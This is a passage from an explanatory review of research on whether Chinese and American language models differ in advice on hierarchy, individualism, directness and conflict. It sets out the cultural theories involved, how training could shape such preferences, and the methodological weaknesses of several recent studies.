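# How Western and Chinese language models differ on hierarchy, individualism, directness and conflict

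## The cultural differences in question and how a model could acquire them

People ask large language models for advice about work, family and friends, as well as for facts and code. American and Chinese companies build most of the widely used models. Long before these models existed, psychologists and management scholars compared Americans and Chinese on their attitudes to rank, their ties to family and colleagues, how directly they speak and how they handle conflict. Researchers have since put many of the same questions to the models to find out whether Chinese models give different advice from Western ones and, if so, why.

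Suppose a manager presents the plan for a product launch in a meeting, and only a junior employee notices that the schedule leaves no time for safety testing. A model could sensibly advise the employee to speak up at once, or to tell the manager privately after the meeting and let the manager announce the correction. Either approach fixes the schedule. Speaking up at once keeps the team from committing to dates it cannot meet, and the employee gets credit for noticing the problem. Telling the manager privately avoids embarrassing the manager in front of subordinates, and it may spare the employee the manager's resentment.

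Each answer implies a position on hierarchy (whether a junior may correct a senior in front of others), individualism (whether the employee's own judgement comes before the group's calm), directness and conflict. Neither answer is inherently American or Chinese, and many people in both countries would say that it depends on the manager. The four dimensions can also vary separately. The employee could raise the matter on the spot but indirectly, by asking which week the testing falls in, or wait for the private talk and then be blunt. An experiment that records only whether the employee spoke up in the meeting therefore misses part of the difference.

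### Rank and the group

The standard measures of hierarchy and individualism come from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analysed surveys of IBM employees conducted between 1967 and 1973. His measure of hierarchy, power distance, is how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept an unequal division of power. Where power distance is high, employees wait for instructions and it is improper for a junior to correct the boss in public, whereas bosses in low power distance societies expect to hear from their staff. A second scale runs from individualism to collectivism. *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (Komisarof and Akaliyski, 2025) follows Hofstede in defining this scale as how tightly a society binds people into groups. People in individualist societies look after themselves and their immediate families, while those in collectivist societies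 belong from birth to close groups, often extended families, which protect them in return for loyalty.

The Culture Factor, a consultancy called Hofstede Insights until 2023, publishes current scores in its *Country Comparison tool*. On a scale from 0 to 100, China scores 80 for power distance and the United States scores 40. For individualism, China scores 43 and the United States 60.

The Culture Factor, a consultancy, replaced its individualism figures on 16 October 2023 but left power distance unchanged, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. China scored 20 in an older table that Boyd, a business professor, reproduced for a course, and Hofstede's original figure for the United States was 91. The revision shrank the gap between the two countries from 71 points to 17. A difference in who was surveyed may be part of the reason. The Culture Factor notes that the IBM sample in the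 United States was mostly white, while the later survey's sample matched the census.

The questions changed too. Hofstede had asked employees what they wanted from a job, and counted personal time, freedom and challenging work towards individualism, and training, good physical conditions and the full use of one's skills towards collectivism. The new scores start from *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (Minkov, Dutt and colleagues, 2017), which uses a survey of 56 countries with questions about rules, religion, fame, favours and punctuality. One item sets a readiness to argue with people of one's own rank against the statement "I usually try to avoid conflicts". Explaining conflict avoidance by this kind of collectivism is therefore partly circular, because avoidance is already part of what the scores measure.

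Minkov, the lead researcher, also merged power distance into the individualism scale, arguing that the two measure parts of the same pattern because individualist countries tend to have low power distance. If he is right, a study that finds a model both more hierarchical and more collectivist may have counted one difference twice.

The old scores remain in use alongside the new. Hofstede's son, Gert Jan Hofstede, objects in *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool* that the revised measure is a different concept under the same name, and he keeps the original scores on the family's website. A researcher who compares a model's answers with "Hofstede's China" therefore has two individualism scores to choose from. A model that scored 43 would match the revised score exactly but be 23 points above the original. Because the questionnaires differ, answers to one should not be placed on the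 other's scale.

Country scores also don't show what a person is thinking when they decide to hold back. Markus and Kitayama (1991), in *Culture and the Self*, proposed that people differ in how they understand the self. Someone with an independent view thinks first of inner traits that stay the same in any company, such as being creative. Someone with an interdependent view thinks first of the self in relation to particular people, such as being polite in front of a professor. Both have opinions, but someone with an interdependent view puts the relationship first and sees controlling those opinions as part of growing up. So the employee who waits until after the meeting may be showing maturity, though an observer with an independent view would see timidity. Markus and Kitayama add that asserting an opinion can also mean something different in an interdependent culture, because a person may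 do it for the sake of the group. The same advice to speak up could therefore come with two quite different reasons, and researchers who count only the advice will miss the difference.

### Directness, face and conflict

The American anthropologist Edward Hall gave the usual account of directness in *Beyond Culture* (1976). In what Hall called low-context communication, the words carry nearly all the meaning. In high-context communication, much of the meaning lies in the setting, the relationship and what both sides already know, so a remark that the schedule looks very efficient can be a warning. Hall placed China and Japan towards the high-context end and the United States towards the low-context end, with Germans and Scandinavians lower still. Hall did not score countries, so directness has no equivalent of Hofstede's tables.

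People sometimes speak indirectly to protect face. In a 1955 essay, the sociologist Erving Goffman defined face as the positive value people claim for themselves through the part they play in an encounter. First Look's *Face-Negotiation Theory*, a teaching outline, calls it the public self-image. A manager who presents a plan claims to be a competent planner, and a correction in front of ten subordinates damages that claim. The communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey built face-negotiation theory on this idea. According to the theory, culture affects whose face people worry about (their own, the other person's, or both), which in turn affects how they handle conflict.

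Researchers usually classify how people handle conflict using five styles that the management scholar Afzalur Rahim set out in 1983. Rahim sorted them by how much concern a person shows for their own interests and for the other side's.

| Style | Concern for self | Concern for the other | In the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrating | High | High | Work out a new schedule together with the manager |
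| Dominating | High | Low | Insist that the plan is wrong until the team changes it |
| Obliging | Low | High | Accept the manager's dates and try to make them work |
| Avoiding | Low | Low | Say nothing |
| Compromising | Middling | Middling | Settle for half of the testing time |

Ting-Toomey later added three more conflict styles, which EBSCO's *Face-negotiation theory* lists as emotional expression, help from a third party and passive aggression. According to McGraw Hill's *Theory Abstracts*, the theory predicts that people in collectivist cultures protect the other person's face, or everyone's, by avoiding, obliging or compromising, while people in individualist cultures defend their own face by dominating, showing emotion or being passive-aggressive.

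In Rahim's grid, avoiding signals little concern for the other person, but in Ting-Toomey's theory it is often a courtesy to them. One reader could therefore classify the private word after the meeting as avoiding, because it prevents a public clash, while another could classify it as integrating, because it still deals with the problem. Anyone who scores a model's advice has to choose between these classifications.

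Surveys of people give the theory some support. *Conflict management style* (Morris, Leung and colleagues, 1998) surveyed young managers in the United States, China, the Philippines and India. The Chinese managers relied more on avoiding, which the researchers attributed to the high value these managers placed on conformity and tradition. The Americans relied more on competing, roughly Rahim's dominating style, which the researchers attributed to the value Americans placed on individual achievement. *Culture, Face Maintenance, and Styles of Handling Interpersonal Conflict* (Ting-Toomey and colleagues, 1991) compared five cultures and found more obliging and avoiding among Chinese and Taiwanese participants than among Americans. The Americans scored higher on dominating than the Japanese and the South Koreans. Later comparisons summarised by NAFSA, an association of international educators,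 also found Germans and Americans more direct, and Chinese and Mexicans more inclined to avoid a dispute or bring in a third party.

Some evidence points the other way. Bresnahan and colleagues (2002) found higher verbal aggressiveness scores among Chinese participants than among Japanese or American ones, although the Americans responded more aggressively to a personal complaint. Most of this research also relies on self-reports, and the two surveys with the clearest results date from the 1990s, so they are a weak guide to what a young engineer in Shenzhen would do in that meeting today.

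### What a national average leaves out

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney made the best-known attack on Hofstede's method in 2002. Hofstede reasoned that because IBM's employees did similar work in the same company, any remaining differences between the subsidiaries had to come from national culture. McSweeney replied that Hofstede had assumed what he needed to prove. Averages for any two groups of employees will differ somewhat, whether or not each group shares a uniform national culture.

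Komisarof and Akaliyski list further objections, now largely accepted by scholars, to the original individualism scores. Few of the questions concern ties between people and their groups, which the scale is supposed to measure. The answers are more than fifty years old. IBM's staff were mostly educated and middle class, which is roughly average in France but in about the top 5 percent in India. Hofstede's first set covered 40 countries, and the ten he added later had samples of 56 to 132 people. Mainland China was in neither group, so its figures rest on later replications or expert estimates. The 2023 revision did not cover power distance, so the score of 80 that researchers use to represent Chinese attitudes to hierarchy has weaker evidence behind it than most of the other scores.

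The newest work on individualism goes further than the 2023 revision. *Individualism–Collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2025) presents a new index for 102 countries and territories. *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025), a University of Sussex report on the research, gives its estimates that Hofstede's figures overstated individualism in the English-speaking West by 27 points and collectivism in East Asia by 22. Japan and the United States scored 2.2 points apart, and the most collectivist countries were Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar. Individualism rose with prosperity. Komisarof and Akaliyski disagree about this picture in a joint article. Komisarof, an American with 27 years in Japan, finds Japan plainly more collectivist than the United States, while Akaliyski, an Eastern European who has lived in Japan and several other countries,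 finds it far more individualist than its reputation suggests.

Culture also varies a good deal within China. Thomas Talhelm and colleagues tested more than a thousand Han Chinese students for a 2014 article in *Science* and found that those from the rice-growing south were more interdependent than those from the wheat-growing north. They proposed that rice farmers had to coordinate with their neighbours for generations because rice takes more labour than wheat and depends on shared irrigation. *New Collectivism Index Offers Dataset for Exploring Regional Differences*, a researcher's account of newer regional data, also reports greater collectivism in southern rice regions. Collectivism varied with wealth too, but even its strongest correlation with regional output left about 70 percent of the variation unexplained.

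Komisarof and Akaliyski note that women and younger, better educated and urban people tend to hold more individualist values. People who write at length online are probably younger and more urban than their country as a whole, so a model that had absorbed Chinese web text perfectly could still be more individualist than the Chinese average.

Hofstede warned that "cultures are not king-size individuals". Applying a national score to one person is an error known as the ecological fallacy, which *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people* takes as its starting point. This is a practical problem, because when Minkov and colleagues tested the items behind their two national scales on individual Americans, the answers fell into four groups, none of which matched either scale. Matsumoto (1999), in *Culture and self*, concluded that the evidence also severely challenged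 Markus and Kitayama's division between independent and interdependent selves. A later project, described in a Maricopa Community Colleges textbook, studied 55 cultural groups in 33 countries and found that a single scale was inadequate. It identified seven separate dimensions, and Japan and the United States each scored above average on some and below on others.

A language model that gives a "Chinese" answer to one survey item about obeying rules may not do so on the next, let alone advise the employee to wait. Survey scores are therefore a reasonable starting point for comparing models, but the advice itself needs to be tested separately.

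### How a model could acquire a preference

Developers make a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a program an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. The program predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Repeated over trillions of words, this produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. Given the opening of a forum post about a manager's faulty schedule, it will continue much as replies to such posts usually do. If most of those replies urged people to speak up, the model will be more likely to produce that advice, even though nobody at the company decided that it should.

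A base model may answer a question with more questions, so developers use post-training to turn it into an assistant. They first train it on example conversations. They then have it write several answers to the same question, and people or another model judge which is best. Further training makes answers like the preferred ones more frequent. Suppose the judges follow a guide that asks for clear, practical help. They may prefer "tell the manager now" to "wait and see what mood she is in" simply because it is clearer and more practical, and the finished model then leans towards directness even though the guide never mentions culture. Developers can also train for particular values explicitly, by writing down how the model should behave and rewarding answers that comply.

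That leaves four possible reasons why two models might give the employee different advice when the employee has mentioned no country or preference.

- Developer origin, the country where the company is based. Its laws, customers and staff could all affect the result.
- Prompt language, the language in which the employee asks. A question in Chinese may draw on patterns that the model learned from Chinese text, and translation can alter the question itself: *lingdao*, a common Chinese word for a boss, literally means "leader".
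- Pretraining data, meaning how much text came from which languages and places, and what people said in it.
- Post-training, including who wrote the examples, who judged the answers and by what rules.

These explanations overlap. A company's home country can affect a model only through the text the company chose or the answers it rewarded. Prompt language matters only because training in one language affected the model differently from training in another. Distinguishing the explanations is still useful, because a company could change the advice within weeks if post-training is responsible, whereas a habit that comes from the pretraining text may be harder to change. If the prompt language accounts for most of the difference, a bilingual employee could get both answers from the same model.

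The most obvious experiment cannot separate these possible causes. A researcher might give the meeting problem many times to an American model in English and to a Chinese model in Chinese, and find that the American model recommends speaking privately in 30 percent of its answers and the Chinese model in 60 percent. The table uses invented numbers to show three situations that would each produce this result.

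| What causes the gap | American model, English | American model, Chinese | Chinese model, English | Chinese model, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt language only | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| The model only | 30% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Half of each | 30% | 45% | 45% | 60% |

The researcher has filled only the outer columns, which are identical in every row. The observed gap of 30 points is the effect of changing the model plus the effect of changing the language, and the total alone does not show how large each one is. Asking both models in both languages fills the middle columns and separates the two effects. It may also show that changing the language affects one model more than the other.

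Even with all four columns, comparing models does not separate the effects of the developer's country, the pretraining data and the post-training. A Chinese model that favours speaking to someone privately might do so because its developer used more Chinese text, because Chinese graders preferred tactful answers, or for a reason specific to that company. Testing several models from each country helps to check the last possibility. It also helps to check whether origin predicts the answer at all, since some studies find that Chinese models often answer like Americans.

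Separating the effects of pretraining and post-training requires a different comparison, between a base model and the assistant its developer made from it. A preference for speaking privately came from the pretraining text if the base model already shows it, and from post-training if only the assistant does. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not release their base versions, so researchers can run this comparison mainly on models with downloadable weights, many of the strongest of which are Chinese.

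## Studies that find Chinese models more hierarchical and collectivist

Five studies published between 2024 and 2026 report that language models reflect some of the culture of their developer's country. Each compares at least one Chinese model with at least one American model and finds a difference in hierarchy, individualism or something closely related. The gaps range from two or three points on a 100-point scale to about fifty. Much of that variation probably comes from how the researchers asked their questions and scored the answers.

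### Ratings on a questionnaire

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used one from GLOBE, a research project on leadership that collected 17,370 responses from 62 societies. GLOBE scores societies on nine dimensions, including power distance, institutional collectivism (sharing resources and acting together) and in-group collectivism (pride in and loyalty to one's family or organisation). The researchers tested four Chinese models (Baidu's Ernie 3.5 and Ernie 4.0, Zhipu's GLM-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-14b) and four American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini), all now several generations old.

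Each prompt gave the model a job, such as middle manager in a certain kind of company, and one of 75 survey statements to rate from 1 to 7. With 163 kinds of company and three ranks of employee, there were 36,675 prompts. The Chinese models averaged 4.70 on power distance, compared with 3.41 for the American models, and scored more than a point higher on both kinds of collectivism.

That looks like the expected result, but the Chinese models also scored higher on the other six dimensions, including assertiveness and gender egalitarianism. A model that tends to give high ratings on every question would produce the same pattern, and GLM-4 seems to do this. Its averages ran from 5.1 to 6.5 across the nine dimensions, with 6.44 on power distance. The other three Chinese models averaged about 4.1 on power distance, close to the neutral point of 4.

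The Chinese models also matched Chinese people poorly. Chinese respondents to the GLOBE survey averaged 3.10 on power distance, so they leaned against concentrated power, while the models leaned towards it. GLOBE's design may explain part of this difference. Respondents rated both how their society is and how it should be, and 3.10 is the "should be" score. They rated the power distance they actually saw at about 5. The sample item that Karinshak and colleagues print is about whether an organisation stresses orderliness, not whether it should, so the comparison may partly be between the models' descriptions of how things are and people's views of how things should be.

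That item is also numbered from 1 for "strongly agree" to 7 for "strongly disagree", although agreeing with it indicates high avoidance of uncertainty, the dimension it measures. Karinshak and colleagues write that the ratings needed no further processing. If they did not reverse such items, a model that agreed with one would have received a low score for it. This could help explain why the American models scored only 2.35 on performance orientation, the degree to which a society rewards achievement, when American respondents scored 6.14. The researchers distrust the ratings for a different reason, which is that they think each model uses rating scales in its own way.

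Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a 40-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each item describes a person, such as someone who wants to be in charge and tell others what to do, and the model rates from 1 to 6 how much that person is like itself. Segerer expected DeepSeek to rate itself less close than the others to power and achievement, and closer to benevolence (caring for the people around one) and universalism (caring for everyone and for nature).

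DeepSeek did rate power and achievement lower, but it gave no extra weight to benevolence and universalism, which all three models rated highly. In Segerer's statistical model, the odds of a higher rating from DeepSeek on the power and achievement items were about an eighth of what its other ratings would predict. The 95 percent interval runs from about one two-hundredth to nine-tenths of the predicted odds, so the effect could be very large or trivial. Only seven of the 40 items concern power and achievement, and Segerer used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the expected direction to reach significance.

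DeepSeek's explanations suggest that its low ratings reflect how it describes itself as an AI much more than collectivism. Asked about impressing others, it answered that as an AI it had no ambitions or personal goals. Gemini also denied any personal desire to impress, but it chose "a little like me" because, it said, its developers and users judge its performance. Segerer acknowledges that DeepSeek's developer may have wanted the chatbot to be neutral or deferential. A model that says it has no ambitions could still advise a user to seek a promotion.

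Wanting power is also different from accepting other people's power over oneself. The items closest to deference are in Schwartz's conservation group, which covers conformity, tradition and security. The three models rated those items about equally, so the study provides no evidence that DeepSeek was more respectful of hierarchy.

### Answers in the model's own words

Karinshak and colleagues put more trust in 900 open-ended questions, 100 for each dimension. They wrote ten per dimension and had GPT-4 generate the rest. Each question described a situation and asked the model for a decision with a short explanation. Four model judges (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Ernie 4.0 and Qwen-72b) then scored the answer from 1 to 7, using a description of how high-scoring and low-scoring societies behave.

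One question closely resembles the product launch meeting. A new employee notices a problem in a plan presented by an experienced senior leader, and the model must decide whether to mention it. GPT-4's answer was to raise it respectfully, perhaps in private. Ernie 4.0's answer was also to raise it, at a suitable moment, with the employee telling the leader that they have an idea to ask about and wondering whether the strategy needs adjusting. The answer added that this gives the leader face. The researchers present both answers as signs of low power distance because both involve speaking up. A power distance score does not capture that Ernie's answer is more indirect and pays explicit attention to face.

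The table gives the average scores on the four dimensions closest to hierarchy, individualism and directness, next to GLOBE's scores for people.

| Dimension | Chinese models | American models | Chinese respondents | American respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 2.53 | 2.45 | 3.10 | 2.85 |
| Institutional collectivism | 4.84 | 4.59 | 4.56 | 4.17 |
| In-group collectivism | 5.10 | 4.51 | 5.09 | 5.77 |
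| Assertiveness | 3.94 | 4.29 | 5.44 | 4.32 |

When the models answered in their own words, the gap in power distance nearly disappeared and was not statistically significant (p = 0.225). Both groups of models gave more egalitarian answers than the people of either country. The gaps in collectivism were smaller than in the ratings but still significant. In one question, a professor can give a bonus point to each student who fills in a course evaluation, or to the whole class if enough students do. All four American models rewarded the individual students, while GLM-4, Qwen and Ernie 3.5 chose the class. But Qwen added that if too few students took part, those who did would still get their point.

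The human survey results make it hard to say that the models absorbed their countries' values. Chinese models scored higher than American models on in-group collectivism, but Chinese respondents scored lower than American respondents. The models and respondents also differed in opposite directions on assertiveness. The models therefore fit the popular view of East and West better than they fit the survey. They may have learned that view from text about the two cultures. Alternatively, the survey may misrepresent the two cultures, since people who say how their society should be may ask for more of whatever they think it lacks.

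The collectivism scores came almost entirely from American models' ratings. The researchers rated 216 answers by hand and used 144 of them to set the weight of each model judge. GPT-4 received a weight of 0.62 and Claude 0.43, while the two Chinese judges received almost none. On the 72 answers held back for testing, the scores differed from the human ratings by 0.64 on average. That is more than any of the gaps in the table, although such errors partly cancel out over hundreds of answers.

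The formula also subtracts 0.37 from any answer written in Chinese. The Chinese models answered in Chinese and the American models in English, so the subtraction lowers only the Chinese models' scores. The correction is reasonable if the judges overrate Chinese text, but the researchers used the same figure for all nine dimensions. Removing the correction alone would widen the gap in power distance from 0.08 to 0.45 and eliminate the gap in assertiveness. The finding that Chinese and American models hardly differ on hierarchy therefore depends on a correction estimated from 144 answers.

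The difference in in-group collectivism is more robust, because removing the correction would increase it from 0.59 to 0.96. However, Lu, Song and Zhang found that switching from English to Chinese changed the answers of both an American and a Chinese model, so some or all of the difference could come from the language.

### Taking sides on debate statements

In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they agreed with statements from Kialo, an online debating site, rather than using a personality questionnaire or scenarios written to measure culture. The final set has 281 statements that bear on at least one of Hofstede's dimensions, including 68 on power distance and 116 on individualism. The American models were GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), and the Chinese models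 were DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters). Each model set out the arguments on both sides before giving its verdict. The researchers ran every question five times and kept the most frequent answer.

To turn verdicts into scores, the researchers labelled each statement by what agreeing with it implies. For power distance, the labels run from −2 (strongly egalitarian) to +2 (strongly accepting of unequal power), with no zero. Disagreeing reverses the sign. Suppose the statement "Unpaid internships should be banned" is labelled −1, because people who support a ban tend to see unpaid work as unequal treatment. The American models generally agreed with it, which would score −1, while the Chinese models tended to disagree, which would score +1. The researchers then averaged the scores and rescaled them so that −2 became 0 and +2 became 100, which would put these two answers at 25 and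 75.

In the main comparison, the Chinese and American models differed in the same direction as Chinese and American people on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. But the researchers counted only the statements that the two groups of models had answered differently. Dropping the shared answers can reveal the direction of a difference, but it greatly exaggerates the size. For example, suppose each of the 68 power distance statements has a label of 1 or −1, and the two groups give the same answer to 60 of them. On the other eight, the Chinese models take the hierarchical side six times. The Chinese models would then score 62.5 on those eight statements and the American models 37.5, a gap of 25 points. Across all 68 statements, the gap would be about 3 points.

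Negru and colleagues also give averages over all the relevant statements, with every model tested in both languages. These are the averages for power distance and individualism on the original scale from −2 to +2. Higher numbers mean more acceptance of hierarchy or more individualism.

| Dimension and prompt language | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance, English | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
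| Power distance, Chinese | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism, English | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Individualism, Chinese | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Every model leaned towards equality and individualism in both languages. When each group answered in its home language, as in the main comparison, the American models averaged −0.31 on power distance and the Chinese models −0.24. That difference is about 2 points on the 100-point scale, whereas Hofstede's scores for the United States and China are 40 points apart. On individualism, the models differ by 3 points and the countries by 17.

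The differences between models from the same country are much larger. In their home languages, Llama scored 0.42 below GPT-4.1 on power distance, and DeepSeek scored 0.39 below Qwen. DeepSeek's score in Chinese was more egalitarian than GPT-4.1's in either language. The slightly higher Chinese average therefore depends on Qwen, and with only two models from each country, replacing one could reverse the result.

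In the table, when all four models answered in English, the two Chinese models scored about 4 points higher on power distance and 3 points lower on individualism than the other two. When all four answered in Chinese, both gaps shrank to about 1 point. The differences therefore run in the same direction even when every model is asked in the same language, although they are small in both languages.

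The researchers report that changing the language made no statistically significant difference in most cases. One exception was DeepSeek, which was more egalitarian on power distance in Chinese, the opposite of what one would expect if Chinese brought out more deference. The translations may partly explain these results, since the researchers used Google Translate and no Chinese speaker checked its output.

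The four models under test also produced the labels. Each model judged every statement in English and in Chinese, which gave eight votes on whether the statement was relevant to a dimension and eight scores for what agreement implied. The researchers took the median score and applied the same labels to every model's answers. This procedure does not automatically favour one country, but it can misdescribe what a disagreement is about. Negru and colleagues read opposition to the internship ban as accepting that powerful people may grant such positions as a privilege. Someone could instead oppose the ban because they think adults should be free to take unpaid work, which is an individualist argument.

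Four people checked a sample of 81 labels. They nearly always agreed that the statements were relevant, but their scores for power distance differed from one another by an average of 1.16 points, more than the gap between a slight and a strong score. Their median score was closer to the models' labels, about half a point away. The annotators came from the United States, the European Union and Eastern Europe, so the check does not show whether Chinese readers would interpret the statements the same way.

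If models reflect their developers' cultures, DeepSeek's low score for power distance needs an explanation. Negru and colleagues suggest that Qwen may express Confucian respect for authority while DeepSeek expresses socialist equality, which would make both authentically Chinese. But by that reasoning, almost any score would count as Chinese. A simpler possibility, which they also suggest, is that DeepSeek's developer had international users in mind. Other Chinese models have given similar results. Haslett and colleagues found Chinese models answering much like Americans, as did Luther and Brown.

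### A much larger gap

*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking differences. It compared GPT-4 with a Chinese model on 200 questions, also using a scale from −2 to +2. GPT-4 scored 1.21 on individualism and −1.05 on power distance, while the Chinese model scored −0.89 and 0.76. Each gap is about half the length of the scale.

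In one of the probes, a software engineer called Meiling has a rare chance to lead her own project, which could define her career. Her team is struggling to meet a deadline on a duller but important project, and her manager asks her to help. GPT-4 advised her to offer the team a small, fixed amount of time and keep the rest for her own project. The Chinese model told her to help the team, because a person's worth lies in what they contribute to the group. The probe combines loyalty to colleagues with obedience to a manager, so the Chinese model's answer alone does not show which of them mattered.

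It is also hard to know how far to trust the numbers. The methods section does not specify which Chinese model the researchers used. It gives Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen as examples, while the results section attributes the answers to ERNIE Bot. The researchers ran each probe only once, so we cannot tell whether either model would give Meiling the same advice a second time. This matters less for an average over 200 probes. A more serious problem is that the article does not explain how the researchers turned written answers into scores, so nobody can repeat the calculation. The article also prints its literature review twice, which suggests that the rest may be poorly edited too.

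The result for hierarchy conflicts with LLM-GLOBE, which tested GPT-4 and two versions of Ernie. GPT-4's open-ended answers were the most hierarchical of the three, scoring 2.89 on power distance, against 2.61 for Ernie 3.5 and 2.26 for Ernie 4.0. Adding back the 0.37 that the formula took off Chinese answers would still leave Ernie 4.0 below GPT-4. Both studies found the Chinese models more collectivist. In LLM-GLOBE, both Ernie models scored about 0.6 higher than GPT-4 on loyalty to the in-group.

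The form of the probes may explain some of the difference in size. Fenech-Borg and colleagues used dilemmas such as Meiling's, judgements of described situations, and associations with stereotypes. Both models scored furthest from neutral on the dilemmas, by an average of 1.35 points for GPT-4 and 1.02 for the Chinese model, compared with 0.89 and 0.65 on the stereotype probes. A dilemma that sets a career against a team makes it harder to recommend a cautious compromise, as models often do.

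In *The Missing Sentence*, the blogger pakesmichael describes a Chinese model suggesting that a woman's wish to run her own life might be pride in disguise. This one answer at first seemed to confirm that Chinese models are collectivist and American ones individualist. After five more days of testing, on newer models including Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5, the blogger concluded that almost none of that story held up. This informal test is weak evidence, but the other evidence for the story comes from older models.

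### Whether a cultural match helps the user

Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, studied both the models' answers and the people who use the models. They first gave multiple-choice forms of established psychological scales to versions 3.5 and 4 of ChatGPT and ErnieBot. Both chatbots largely reflected the norms, values and habits of thought of their own country. Tan (2024) had already reported this comparison in a doctoral dissertation, *AI and creativity*, so the results describe models from 2024 or earlier.

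Both Chinese versions came from Baidu, so the result may be specific to that company. Fixed answer options may also produce differences that disappear when models write freely, as happened with power distance in LLM-GLOBE.

Tan and colleagues then had people work with a model on local and global creative tasks. On the local tasks, people whose culture matched the model's produced more useful solutions, though not more novel ones. The match made no difference on the global tasks. They attribute the benefit to flow, the feeling of being fully absorbed in a task. They repeated the findings in a field study that used reports from employees and their supervisors.

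The results suggest that the choice of model can affect people's work, but hierarchy or collectivism may not be the reason. If someone in Chengdu is planning a promotion for a neighbourhood restaurant, ErnieBot might help more than ChatGPT because it knows more about local festivals, delivery apps and what people there like to eat. Better local knowledge would also explain why the benefit appeared only on local tasks, and why the solutions became more useful but not more original. To test the effect of values alone, researchers would have to give everyone a model with the same local knowledge and vary only the attitudes in its advice.

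## Studies that find Chinese models answering like Americans

Several teams have compared Chinese models' answers with those of people in China and the United States, and found that the models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Comparing the models only with American models would not show this, because a Chinese model can differ from an American one without resembling Chinese people. The two most detailed comparisons appeared in December 2025. One used surveys about morality and the other used Hofstede's questionnaire.

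### Moral judgements

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models. The Chinese models included DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Ernie 4.5 and Kimi K2, and the American models included GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models.

Each model answered two surveys. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements about six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. The second survey was 19 items from the World Values Survey, which ask respondents to rate how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers ran each survey 20 times in every condition and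 averaged the answers. They already had answers to the first survey from 517 Chinese and 515 American people, and to the second from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people.

Some people use the ends of a rating scale while others stay near the middle, so the researchers first z-scored the ratings. From each rating, they subtracted that person's or model's average, then divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the respondent's ratings spread. The result gives each item's importance relative to the same respondent's other answers. Here is an invented example with three items.

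| | Care | Loyalty | Authority | After z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American respondent | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Chinese respondent | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0, 1.22, −1.22 |
| Model | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

The model's ratings are milder than the American's, but both put care first and authority last in even steps, so their z-scores are identical.

Cosine similarity then measures how closely two sets of scores match. It is the sum of the item-by-item products of the scores, divided by the product of the two sets' lengths, where a set's length is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. For any pair in this table, the two lengths multiply to 3. The model and the American get (1.5 + 0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1, the highest possible value. For the model and the Chinese respondent, only the authority scores contribute, which gives 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. A value of 0 means unrelated priorities,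 and −1 means opposite ones.

Cosine similarity can show that a model ranks authority below care, but not how much authority the model accepts, which matters for studying hierarchy. In the example, the model rates authority twice as high as the American does, yet their cosine similarity is still perfect.

Haslett and colleagues compared each model's English answers with those of American respondents and its Chinese answers with those of Chinese respondents. All 20 models were still closer to the Americans. On the moral questionnaire, the models' similarity to Americans was about .175 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, and this gap did not differ significantly by developer origin (p > .7).

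On the World Values Survey items, the models' overall lean toward American answers was .30, and developer origin changed it by .03, a tenth as much. The lean was roughly .285 for the Chinese models and .315 for the American ones. This comparison covers eight Chinese and seven American models, because five others refused some of the items in all 20 attempts.

The researchers also tried to steer the models by varying the prompt language and telling them they were from China or the United States. The table gives the average rise in similarity when each factor matched the respondents' country.

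| Factor that matches the respondents | Moral questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt language | .017 | .042 |
| Persona | .014 | .038 |
| Developer origin | .004 | .008 |

These effects are small, but each one changes the gap by twice the figure shown, because a change such as switching from English to Chinese moves a model closer to Chinese respondents and also further from Americans. On the World Values Survey items, going from an American persona in English to a Chinese persona in Chinese would therefore narrow the gap by about .16. That is a larger shift than the researchers suggest when they say that language and persona only slightly reduced the American lean, though it was not enough to remove that lean.

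### A control that partly failed

One check makes the results from the moral questionnaire hard to interpret. The researchers averaged the Chinese respondents' answers and compared that average with the answers of individual Chinese and American people. The average should be closer to the Chinese individuals, and it was for the World Values Survey items, but it was slightly closer to the Americans on the moral questionnaire.

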